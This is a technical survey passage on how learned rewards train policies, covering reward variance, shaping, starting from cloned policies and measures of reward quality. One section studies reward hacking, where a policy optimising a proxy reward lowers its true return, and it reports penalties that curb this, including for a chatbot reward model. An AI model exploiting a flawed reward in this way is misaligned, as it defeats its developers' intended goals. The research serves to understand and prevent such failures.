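Reward variance measures how widely a reward spreads its scores over what the current policy is likely to do. For a policy $\pi$ and a learned reward $f$, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}[f] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(f(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}[f(y')]\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(f(y) - f(y')\big)^2\Big]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are complete episodes, or complete answers if the policy is a language model. The second form is half the average squared difference between the scores of two random episodes. For the novice above, the variance is about 0.0067 under the true reward and 0.00000067 under the learned one, which is 10,000 times smaller.

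In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023), Razin, Zhou and colleagues proved that low variance limits the policy gradient. For a policy that chooses its outputs with the softmax function,

$$\big\|\nabla_{\theta} J(\pi_\theta, f)\big\| \;\leq\; 6\,L\,\kappa\,\big(\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\theta}[f]\big)^{1/3}$$

where $L$ is the length of the output and $\kappa$ measures how strongly the policy's logits respond to its parameters. The bound holds whether the average reward is good or bad, so a gradient near zero doesn't mean that the policy is near its best.

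A small gradient at the start could still grow quickly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues ruled this out by showing that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives are small too. The policy therefore starts in a wide flat region and takes a long time to leave it. If $t$ is the time that the return needs to rise by a fixed amount, then

$$t \;\geq\; C \cdot \big(\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}[f]\big)^{-1/3}$$

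where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $C$ depends on the size of the rise, the output length and the response of the logits. The bound applies to the true return as well as the learned one.

With 10,000 times less variance, the minimum time is about 22 times as long, other terms being equal. The actual time can increase by more than that. If the robot's policy has one logit per outcome, its first small improvement takes about 100 times as long, because the learned scores for A, B and C are exactly one hundredth of the true ones.

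How much this delay matters depends on how the outcomes are related. If learning to get from A to C helps the learner reach D, as learning to stand helps with walking, a learner that can't detect the difference between A and C may never start improving. If the outcomes are unrelated, flattening the low scores could even help by making the policy slower to settle on C, much as in Shang and colleagues' examples of mediocre answers.

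High reward variance at the start doesn't guarantee fast learning either, since the variance can collapse once the policy settles on a mediocre answer. *MMR1* (2025), which trains models to reason about images and text, does prove that for a basic policy gradient algorithm, the expected improvement from an update is at least proportional to the reward variance. But that improvement is measured by the training reward, which could be wrong.

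### When a less accurate reward teaches faster

Accuracy, measured by how often a reward ranks pairs of outputs correctly, depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends on the distances between them. Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward can have low variance. They show that for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward takes arbitrarily long to raise the true return by a given amount, while some almost wholly inaccurate reward raises it much faster.

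The accurate reward ranks every output correctly but gives all the likely ones nearly the same score. The inaccurate reward gives one good output a far higher score than everything else and ranks the rest backwards. With the robot's five outcomes, it could give 1 to E and 0.003, 0.002, 0.001 and 0 to A, B, C and D. It would then order only four of the ten pairs correctly, the ones that include E. With $n$ possible outputs, the share of correct pairs is at most $2/n$, which is close to zero for a language model. A policy can still learn from this reward because the good output scores so far above the rest.

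This requires the policy to already produce the good output sometimes, and the time needed is at most on the order of 1 divided by that output's starting probability. The theorem shows only that such a pair of rewards exists. Razin and colleagues stress that accurate rewards are not bad for training in general. At almost any level of accuracy, some rewards train a policy quickly and others slowly.

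Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal when it is used to pick the best of several answers a policy has generated, rather than to train the policy. Moving the reward's scores closer together doesn't change which answer it picks, because the same answer still scores highest.

### Why the starting policy matters

A reward's variance depends on the policy. The robot's learned reward has a variance of 0.20 under a policy that produces C, D and E equally often, compared with 0.13 for the true reward. So the learned reward is nearly useless to the novice but gives this more skilled policy a strong signal.

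Razin and colleagues prove this for two rewards and two groups of starting policies. Each reward gives a high score to one good answer and the same low score to everything else, but the two rewards favour different answers. Policies in the first group often produce the first answer and almost never the second, while the reverse is true of the second group. Each group learns quickly from the reward that favours the answer it often produces, and arbitrarily slowly from the other. All the policies start with the same true return, so a difference in initial skill can't explain the difference in speed.

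How well a reward trains a policy therefore depends on the policy. Passing a test on one set of policies, such as clones, is weak evidence of how fast the reward would train a policy that behaves differently.

### Experiments with language models

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on language models, with rewards learned from preferences instead of expert demonstrations. A strong existing reward model served as the true reward. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained five reward models on different mixtures of these pairs. The share of prompts with answers written by the starting policy, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, ranged from 0 to 100 percent across the mixtures, and the other prompts had answers from other models. They also built a perfectly accurate but flat reward by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. They put all the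 rewards on a common scale so that differences in variance would not just reflect different units.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Accurate but flat | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

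Training on the accurate but flat reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the true reward. But with longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of rewards, one of which was designed to be accurate but train the policy slowly, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general.

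A second experiment used four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to train several language models of up to 3 billion. The best reward model depended on which language model was being trained. High variance makes a policy change quickly, but the change is only useful if the reward model is accurate. One reward model had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise to match.

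The theory simplifies training by assuming exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The bound on training time covers ordinary language models, but the theorems that compare rewards also assume a separate logit for every possible answer. Razin and colleagues say the analysis extends to any reinforcement learning task with a softmax policy, wherever the reward comes from. Many robot policies instead sample continuous movements from a normal distribution, so the theorems don't cover them directly, although small differences in score still mean small advantages.

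### Why simple fixes do little

Multiplying every learned score by 100 would restore the robot novice's original gradient. But in practice, a learner estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples, and multiplying the rewards amplifies the noise in that estimate as much as the signal. Razin and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and saw the same pattern as before.

Razin and colleagues (2023) tested other common remedies on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about passages of text. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached an average reward of 0.116 on held-out questions. Raising the learning rate gave at most 0.048, making the model's choices more random gave at most 0.118, and adding a bonus for randomness gave at most 0.113. Supervised training on example answers before reinforcement learning raised the average reward to 0.544. With only 1 percent of the examples and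 40 percent of the supervised updates, the model still reached 96 percent of the reward it got after the full supervised phase.

Optimisers that rescale their steps don't solve the problem either. They rescale the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt with almost no reward variance still contributes almost nothing compared with other prompts.

The 2023 paper tested whether poor exploration alone could explain these failures, since a language model tries only a few of the vast number of answers it can write. The experiments used classification tasks with so few labels that the exact gradient could be computed without sampling. The researchers first trained each network to favour several random labels for every example, then gave a reward of 1 for a single label and −1 for the rest. For some examples the rewarded label was not among the favoured ones, so nearly everything the network was likely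 to choose scored −1. Reinforcement learning made very slow progress on those examples even with exact gradients, so better sampling would not have been enough. Supervised learning quickly reached the maximum reward.

*ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to a language model's rewards to raise their variance, and reports faster training. But noise unrelated to an answer's quality doesn't change the average policy gradient, so any benefit must come from something else, such as random movement that carries the policy out of a flat region.

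### Why the imitation game ignores shaping

A reward can also teach slowly because its differences arrive too late in an episode. Potential-based shaping can help by moving points around within the episode, which can make it much easier to see which action earned them. The total for a complete episode stays the same, so shaping doesn't change reward variance as defined above and wouldn't help with the robot's five outcomes.

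In the game behind inverse reinforcement learning, the reward player gains nothing by choosing a well-shaped reward. Its objective is the difference $J(\pi_E, f) - J(\pi, f)$, which shaping doesn't change because it adds the same amount to both returns. Two rewards that differ only in shaping therefore get the same score, even if one guides a beginner at every step and the other misleads it until the last. Sapora and colleagues note that Ng and Russell asked in 2000 whether inverse reinforcement learning could be designed to recover "easy" rewards.

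In theory, the ideal potential is $V^*(s)$, the total reward the best policy would collect from state $s$ onward. Suppose a robot is in a corridor with three squares followed by a goal worth 10 points, and every move costs 1 point. The best policy's values on the squares are 7, 8 and 9. With these as the potential, a step forward scores 0, standing still scores −1 and a step back scores −2. Without shaping, all three score −1 until the robot is next to the goal. The shaped reward penalizes every mistake immediately, so the learner doesn't need to plan ahead.

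An expert trained by reinforcement learning comes with an estimate of this value function, called its critic. But the critic was trained on the states that a strong policy visits. Those may not include a robot lying on its back, so the critic's value for that state could be almost anything. A novice spends its first episodes in such states, just when shaping is most useful. Correcting the estimate would require running the expert from a wide range of states that it doesn't normally enter.

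### Evolving a shaping term

EvIL, the method that Sapora and colleagues built on their IRL++ rewards, avoids estimating the value function. It searches directly for a potential that makes new policies learn faster:

1. Start with a neural network for the potential and make 64 copies, each with small random changes to its weights.
2. For each copy, train a new policy from scratch on the IRL++ reward plus that copy's shaping term.
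3. Record the policy's learned return after every update and add up the results. This gives the area under the learning curve, which is larger when the policy improves earlier.
4. Move the original network's weights towards the changes that gave the larger areas, and repeat for 300 generations.

Every candidate has to help an untrained policy, so the search covers the states where the expert's critic is least reliable. The search doesn't need the true reward, but without that reward it can't correct errors in the learned one. If the learned reward favors the wrong goal, a policy would also reach that goal sooner.

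The evolved term improved training on IRL++ rewards for all four simulated robots. In Hopper and Humanoid, new policies matched or exceeded the expert, and in Ant they scored thousands of points more than policies trained on a standard learned reward. Shaping with the expert's critic helped in Ant but slowed learning in Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. Sapora and colleagues suspect this is because the states a novice visits differ from the expert's by different amounts in each robot. With the evolved terms, policies also learned faster and reached higher final scores than with IRL++ alone in environments with occasional random actions or altered limbs.

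The search uses a population of 64 over 300 generations, so it has to train 19,200 new policies. For Hopper and Walker, each one trained for only the first 20 percent of a normal run, which still adds up to 3,840 full runs. Sapora and colleagues accept that in the real world the search would probably use more resources than it saved. They recommend it when it can run in a simulator that uses few resources, so that only the final training has to happen on a real robot.

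### Judging a reward by the policy it produces

Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, change the question that reward learning asks. A discriminator's reward is good if it separates the expert from the learner. In BC-IRL, a reward is good if a policy updated on it acts more like the expert. For a reward $f_\psi$ with parameters $\psi$, one round computes

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta, f_\psi), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \pi_E}\Big[\big(\pi_{\theta'}(s) - a\big)^2\Big]$$

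The first step improves the policy on the current reward, using episodes it collects itself. The second measures how far the improved policy's actions are from the expert's in the recorded states. This is the ordinary cloning loss, but it updates the reward instead of the policy. The algorithm uses the chain rule to find how a small change in the reward would have changed $\theta'$, then adjusts $\psi$ to reduce the loss. A reward that is flat where the learner currently is can't move the policy towards the expert, so this objective discourages flatness, unlike a discriminator's.

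Szot and colleagues first tested this on a point that has to move to the centre of a flat area, with four demonstrations from different directions. BC-IRL learned a reward that rose steadily towards the centre from everywhere in the area. AIRL, an earlier method by Fu and colleagues, learned a reward that was high along the four demonstrated paths and uniformly low elsewhere. Szot and colleagues then used each reward to train new policies from scratch for 5 million steps, from starting points outside the demonstrations. The policies' average squared distance from the goal was 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward and 0.53 with AIRL's, although AIRL's results varied widely over three runs.

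Learning from AIRL's reward was slow here, but the reward was not wrong. After 15 million steps, the new policy had found the high scores at the centre, and it finished at a distance of 0.08. Another method, guided cost learning, failed even from familiar starting points. The policy trained alongside its reward reached the goal exactly, but a new policy trained on the frozen reward ended at a distance of 2.07.

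A harder test used a simulated seven-jointed arm that had to reach a target. The 100 demonstrations covered targets in a cube with 20-centimetre sides, and the tests used larger cubes. New policies trained from scratch on each frozen reward, while the cloned policy had no further training:

| Side of the test cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 86% |
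| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 35% |

The two rewards trained new policies about equally well until the targets were far from the demonstrations. Reaching is also a simple task that doesn't require standing up or balancing first, so these results don't show that BC-IRL would help a novice policy learn to walk.

BC-IRL also compromises to save training steps. It takes one policy step for each change to the reward and carries the policy over from round to round instead of training from scratch each time. This takes far less compute than EvIL's search, but it checks the reward on only one policy at a time, and late in the run that policy already acts much like the expert.

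## Starting reinforcement learning from the cloned policy

If a learned reward is reliable only near expert behaviour, an obvious approach is to start training there. A cloned policy already behaves much like the expert, so reinforcement learning could start from the clone's weights instead of random ones and skip the early part of training, where the reward is misleading.

The reply depends on three premises. The clone has to start where no dip in the reward separates it from better behaviour. The learner then has to stay among the kinds of behaviour for which someone has checked the reward. Within that region, the reward also has to give some better behaviour a higher score than the clone's.

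### Where the clone starts

In the two-step task with the room and the box, training succeeds when $p + q$ starts above 0.5. All the clones that enter the room meet this condition, but a clone trained on two or three recordings might not. If it entered the room in 30 percent of episodes and fetched the box in 10 percent of those, training on the learned reward would teach it to stay outside.

*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) compared agents that started from cloned policies with agents that started from random weights, though it used hand-written rewards. The agents played Klask, a tabletop game in which a player can lose a point by steering its own piece into its own goal. When goals were the only reward, two of the five agents that started from random weights ended up repeatedly scoring against themselves, at rates of 0.56 and 0.49. None of the five that started from clones exceeded 0.24. With a denser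 reward that also scored play between goals, the starting point made no detectable difference. With only five runs per condition, the difference in self-scoring was not statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that a cloned start helps most when the reward gives an untrained agent little guidance.

### Losing the cloned behaviour

*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which a cloned policy got worse as soon as adversarial training began and lost most of its initial advantage.

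*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) reports that two existing methods, when started from clones, quickly lost the cloned behaviour because their rewards started out random. Freezing a finished reward removes that cause, but many algorithms also guide the policy with a critic that starts out random. An untrained critic can rate a poor action above the clone's even when the reward is exactly right.

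In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) saw such drops in robot policies trained on true success rewards. On one task, the starting policy almost always succeeded, and one of the methods they tested took about 300,000 steps to return to that level.

### A reward that agrees with the clone

Coherent soft imitation learning, Watson and colleagues' method, derives the reward from the cloned policy, so the clone is already the best policy for that reward when reinforcement learning begins.

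The derivation uses a version of reinforcement learning that subtracts a penalty for departing from a fixed policy $p$, which here chooses uniformly among all actions. A temperature $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is then

$$\pi(a \mid s) = p(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $Q$ and $V$ include the penalty. Taking logarithms gives $Q(s,a) - V(s) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{p(a \mid s)}$. Since $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state,

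$$\alpha \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{p(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] - V(s)$$

The right-hand side is the reward $r$ with potential-based shaping, where $V$ is the potential. So if the expert is optimal in this sense, the log ratio of the expert's policy to $p$ is a shaped version of the true reward. Watson and colleagues replace the expert's policy with the clone and use $f(s,a) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi_{BC}(a \mid s)}{p(a \mid s)}$ as the reward.

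Suppose a robot has four possible actions and $\alpha$ is 1. In a familiar state, the clone chooses one action 70 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. The most likely action gets a reward of $\log(0.70/0.25)$, or 1.03, and each of the others gets −0.92. In a state unlike any recording, the clone should choose all four equally often, so every action gets a reward of 0. A robot that has drifted away from the recorded states can then increase its reward by returning to them.

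An ordinary network doesn't behave this way, because its predictions far from the data can be almost anything. Watson and colleagues therefore give the network a wide final layer with a periodic activation function, which brings its predictions back to roughly uniform in unfamiliar states. They first train the critic on the demonstrations, so that it too is consistent with the cloned policy.

Reinforcement learning then continues at a lower temperature, $\beta$, because the clone is already optimal at the original one. For a single decision with $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy chooses the favourite action 94 percent of the time instead of 70 percent. In longer tasks, the learner can also learn by practice which actions lead back to familiar states. Training diverged when the penalty pulled the policy towards uniform choice, so in practice Watson and colleagues penalise departures from the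 clone instead.

This reward contains no information about the task beyond the clone's predictions. If the clone's most probable action is wrong, the lower temperature makes that mistake more frequent. The method can improve on the clone mainly by following its predictions more consistently and by recovering after a slip.

The ability to recover can improve an agent's score a lot. In a small simulated world with one goal and one forbidden state, the clone matched the expert's score of 1.237. When random disturbances pushed the agents off course, the expert scored 0.052, the clone 0.002 and coherent imitation 0.044, although GAIL did almost as well as coherent imitation. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, where adversarial methods struggled, coherent imitation matched or beat the clone. It also needed less practice than a comparison method that had the true reward.

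Watson and colleagues admit that it is unclear when a clone is good enough to serve as a reward. Their method solved some complex control tasks from a single demonstration, even though the clone itself was ineffective. But when a clone trained on many demonstrations failed to fit a nut onto a peg from camera images, their method failed too.

Scherer and colleagues have since improved the critic and the image processing, and the new version did much better on that nut task. They also applied it to π0.5, a large pretrained robot model, by freezing the model and averaging its actions with those of a small policy that kept learning. On six simulated tasks, theirs was the only method whose success rate never fell below the starting level. Success at threading rose from 14 to 92 percent, but success at a long assembly task barely improved.

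A real robot pushing a cube along a track achieved near-perfect results after about 28 minutes of practice. π0.5 reached only about 50 percent with the same amount of extra demonstration data. However, Scherer and colleagues warn that a weak cloned policy slows learning and that the reward reinforces an expert's bad habits, such as hesitation.

None of this shows that the reward could train a policy from scratch. A policy with random weights would spend its first episodes mostly in states unlike those in the expert data, where this reward is close to 0 for every action.

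### Pretraining the policy and the reward together

Xu and colleagues explain why a cloned start helps so little when the reward keeps changing, as it does in GAIL. They prove an upper bound on the gap in true return between the expert and the learner after $K$ rounds. Part of the bound depends on how far the starting policy $\pi_1$ is from the expert, and cloning reduces that part. Another part depends on the starting reward $f_1$:

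$$\frac{1}{K}\Big[\big(J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi_1, r)\big) - \big(J(\pi_E, f_1) - J(\pi_1, f_1)\big)\Big]$$

If the expert earns 10 and the clone 6 under the true reward, and an untrained reward gives both 3, this term is $4/K$. Xu and colleagues call it the bottleneck, since cloning the policy does nothing to improve $f_1$. The argument matters mainly for weak clones. A clone that behaves almost exactly like the expert earns nearly the same as the expert under any reward, so the term is small whatever $f_1$ is.

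Their remedy is to start the reward at $\log \pi_{BC}(a \mid s)$, so that a single round of cloning supplies both the policy and the reward. The term above contains only differences between returns, which shaping doesn't change, so a shaped version of the true reward is good enough. With $N$ recordings of $T$ steps each, $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, they prove that the term is then at most of the order of

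$$\frac{C\,|S|\,|A|\,T^2}{K N}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states, between how often the clone visits a state and how often the expert does. If the clone ends up on the floor 100 times as often as the expert, $C$ is at least 100. If the expert never falls and the clone sometimes does, $C$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The theorem is therefore least useful for clones that drift, which have the most to gain from further training.

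Xu and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated control tasks, with three runs each. With only the policy cloned, learning was about as fast as with no pretraining, and it was unstable on two tasks. Pretraining the reward as well made learning faster and steadier, most clearly when a two-legged robot learned to stand and walk. The theory covers only small tasks with a table of states and actions, but the experiments used neural networks. The reward also kept changing during training, so the results don't show how well the final reward would work if frozen.

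### Penalties for leaving the clone

Someone who already has a learned reward can keep it and penalise the learner for straying from the clone. *Correlated Proxies* gives a theory of such penalties. It calls a learned reward $f$ a correlated proxy if its correlation $\rho$ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that some base policy $\pi_0$ visits:

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}\!\left[\frac{f(s,a) - J(\pi_0, f)}{\sigma_f} \cdot \frac{r(s,a) - J(\pi_0, r)}{\sigma_r}\right] > 0$$

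Here $\mu_0(s,a)$ is the share of time the base policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps weighted less. $J$ is the average reward per step under the same weights, and $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_r$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards. The definition places no condition on states that the base policy never visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy that optimises $f$ has a lower true return than $\pi_0$.

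Ranking clones correctly doesn't show that $\rho$ is high, because the ranking depends only on each policy's average reward, while $\rho$ is calculated from individual steps within one policy. In practice, $\rho$ can be low. In the experiments by Sapora and colleagues, a standard adversarial reward had a correlation of about zero with the true reward on the states its own learner visited.

If $\rho$ is positive, any policy $\pi$ that stays within the states and actions of the base policy satisfies

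$$\frac{J(\pi, r) - J(\pi_0, r)}{\sigma_r} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J(\pi, f) - J(\pi_0, f)}{\sigma_f} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_0)}\right)$$

where $\chi^2(\mu_\pi \| \mu_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\mu_\pi / \mu_0 - 1\big]$ measures how differently the two policies spend their time. The learned reward has a part that follows the true reward and a part unrelated to it. The square root is the most that the unrelated part could have contributed to the gain in learned return.

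Suppose $\rho$ is 0.8 and training raises the learned return by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 2, the true return must have risen by at least 0.19 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true return may have fallen. The method subtracts a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the learned return and trains on the difference. It estimates $\chi^2$ with a discriminator that distinguishes the learner's behaviour from the base policy's.

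The usual penalty in language-model training compares the policies' action probabilities, not how often they visit each state. The hovering robot shows why this can fail. Suppose that when the clone has the cup above the table, it keeps holding it with 90 percent probability at each step, and the steps on which it does so take up 5 percent of its time. A policy that never lets go changes the action probabilities only slightly, so a $\chi^2$ penalty on actions is about 0.11. But this policy spends nearly all its time holding the cup above the table, so the same penalty on visited states and actions is about 19. *Correlated Proxies* proves that almost all penalties on action probabilities fail to guarantee a lower bound like the one above in general.

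The experiments mostly used flawed hand-written rewards, so they are indirect evidence about expert data. The fifth task used a reward model for a chatbot. The figures are median true returns over five runs:

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visited states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
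| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as for actions | not tested |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the base policy it was meant to improve on. Penalising visited states and actions prevented this in all the tasks. For the chatbot, each answer counts as a single decision, so the two penalties are the same. These results are favourable because the researchers used the true return to choose the strength of each penalty, and a practitioner wouldn't know the true return.

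Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the penalised policies sometimes still visited states that the base policy never reached, because the discriminator had received too few training updates to detect them. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced such visits. They also trained the policy against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the learned one. This improved worst-case returns, but they know of no principled way to choose the correlation. They searched over values and settled on 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin.

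### When the clone is too sure of itself

A penalty can also cause trouble of its own. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied the common version, which uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For continuous movements, a clone often predicts a normal distribution with mean $m(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(s)$. The penalty then pulls an action $a$ towards the clone's mean with a strength proportional to

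$$\frac{|a - m(s)|}{\sigma(s)^2}$$

If the action is 0.1 from the mean, this pull is 10 when $\sigma$ is 0.1 and 1,000 when $\sigma$ is 0.01. A strong pull is reasonable only where the clone has data to support its predictions. But when Rudner and colleagues cloned demonstrations of a simulated hand opening a door, the predicted variance was small near the recordings and fell almost to zero elsewhere. The penalty was therefore strongest where the clone had the least data.

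In one experiment, several reference policies had the same mean predictions and differed only in their variance. Acting on the means alone opened the door about 80 percent of the time. With variances from standard neural networks, including ensembles, the learner never succeeded more than about 20 percent of the time, and its performance eventually declined. Setting a minimum variance didn't prevent these failures. With variances from a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data, the learner succeeded nearly every time. It trained on the true reward throughout, so reward errors can't explain the failures.

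Gaussian processes slow down as the dataset grows. With 15,000 data points, a round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12. Two years later, Watson and colleagues introduced a periodic layer that approximates a Gaussian process inside a neural network, and Scherer and colleagues still use it with camera images. The problem remains for anyone who penalises departures from an ordinary clone.

### How much room the clone leaves

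Even a penalty that works as intended may leave the learner little room to improve. In the insulin task, training with the penalty on visited states and actions achieved 86 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, it achieved only 11 percent, possibly because good pandemic rules lie too far from the base policy for a learner under this penalty to reach.

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) describes the same trade-off for language models. Tying a model to a fixed reference keeps training stable but limits how good the model can get. Letting the reference change along with the model led to substantially higher rewards. If the learned reward is flawed, though, this freedom could also lead the learner to behaviour that nobody has checked.

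A clone can also omit actions that the learner needs. Suppose an expert turns left 10 percent of the time in a state that appears in five recordings. There is a 59 percent chance that none of the five shows a left turn. If none does, a clone that copies the observed frequencies will never turn left in that state. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* that such omissions can prevent reinforcement learning from matching the demonstrator if it learns only from what the clone tries. A penalty that compares the learner's visited states and actions with the clone's makes this worse, because it becomes infinite if the learner takes an action that the clone never takes.

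Wagenmaker and colleagues train the clone to allow for expert actions that the recordings might have missed. If a state has two possible actions and the recordings show five right turns and no left turns, they estimate the probability of a left turn as $1/7$, or about 14 percent, and mix a little of this estimate into the ordinary clone. The added variety shrinks as a state is recorded more often, so it does little harm where the expert's behaviour is clear. For robots with continuous movements, they train several networks on resampled demonstrations and add more noise to the clone's training actions where the networks disagree.

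They then let a simulated arm practise lifting a block for 1,000 episodes, learn which actions tend to succeed, and choose the most promising of several actions generated by the clone. Success reached 74 percent with the wider clone and 59 percent with a standard one. These experiments used true success as the reward. With a learned reward, a wider clone would also reach more states where the reward might be wrong.

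## Measures of reward quality and how well they predict training

Training a policy on every candidate reward takes a lot of compute, so researchers often compare rewards first with a measure that takes less. The measure is useful only if rewards that score well on it also train good policies. Three common measures are ranking accuracy, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) and the EPIC distance.

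### Ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy is the usual measure for rewards that train language models. The test set $\mathcal{S}$ contains prompts $x$, each with a preferred answer $y^+$ and one or more rejected answers $y^-_1, \dots, y^-_K$. In the definition that Shang and colleagues use, a reward $f$ gets credit for an example only if it scores the preferred answer above every rejected one:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{\mathcal{S}} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_k f(x, y^-_k) < f(x, y^+)\Big]$$

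Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the reward scores the chosen answer above every rejected one, so with three rejected answers per prompt, guessing scores 25 percent. A main reason for its popularity is that calculating it requires someone's choices between answers but not the true reward. It ignores how far apart the scores are and which policy will train on the reward, though that policy may never write anything like the test answers.

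### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

TAC compares how two rewards rank whole episodes that begin in the same state. If the rewards put $C$ pairs of episodes in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, with no ties, then

$$\mathrm{TAC} = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Kendall's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0.6 when 80 percent of the pairs are in the same order. Comparing episodes from the same starting state matters because potential-based shaping subtracts a different amount from the returns of episodes that start in different states.

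A person's ranking of the episodes can replace the true reward, but the result depends heavily on which episodes are in the set. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* used episodes that learners encountered while training on learned rewards. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) used 500 episodes from checkpoints of a policy training on the true reward. Such a set can include poor, middling and good behaviour, so it is a harder test than a few good clones. But it could easily miss behaviour that only a flawed reward encourages, such as holding a cup above the table until time runs out.

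### The EPIC distance

EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, compares two rewards on single steps instead of whole episodes. Gleave and colleagues introduced it in 2021. As Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, explain, it first removes any potential-based shaping and then measures the correlation between the rewards over a fixed distribution of steps. To remove the shaping, it replaces $f$ with

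$$\tilde{f}(s,a,s') = f(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma f(s',A,S') - f(s,A,S') - \gamma f(S,A,S')\big]$$

where the states $S$ and $S'$ and the action $A$ are random draws from fixed distributions. If $f$ contains a shaping term, the average on the right contains the same term with the opposite sign, and the two cancel. EPIC does the same to the true reward $r$ and turns the correlation $\rho$ between the results into a distance:

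$$D(f, r) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \rho)}$$

The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only in shaping, a constant or a positive scale factor, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Judging a learned reward this way requires the true reward. The random draws can also include impossible steps, such as a robot lying on the floor one moment and walking the next. A later measure, DARD, uses only steps that can happen, and STARC generalises both.

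EPIC removes shaping, so it can't distinguish a reward whose shaping helps a policy early in training from one whose shaping misleads it. For example, the EPIC distance between the two shaped versions of the corridor reward is 0.

None of the three measures reliably detects a reward that is too flat for a novice. In the example of the robot with five outcomes, the learned reward barely separates the three that a novice produces, yet ranking accuracy is 100 percent and TAC is 1. The EPIC distance is only about 0.07 if the sample contains all five outcomes equally often. It is exactly 0 if the sample contains only the novice's three outcomes, because their learned scores are the true scores divided by 100 and EPIC ignores scale.

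### Forgiving harmless errors

Shang and colleagues adapted ranking accuracy to take account of the policy. Let $\bar{V}(x)$ be the average learned reward of answers that the starting policy writes to prompt $x$. Harm-aware accuracy is

$$\mathrm{HAcc}(f) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{\mathcal{S}} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_k f(x, y^-_k) < \max\big\{f(x, y^+),\, \bar{V}(x)\big\}\Big]$$

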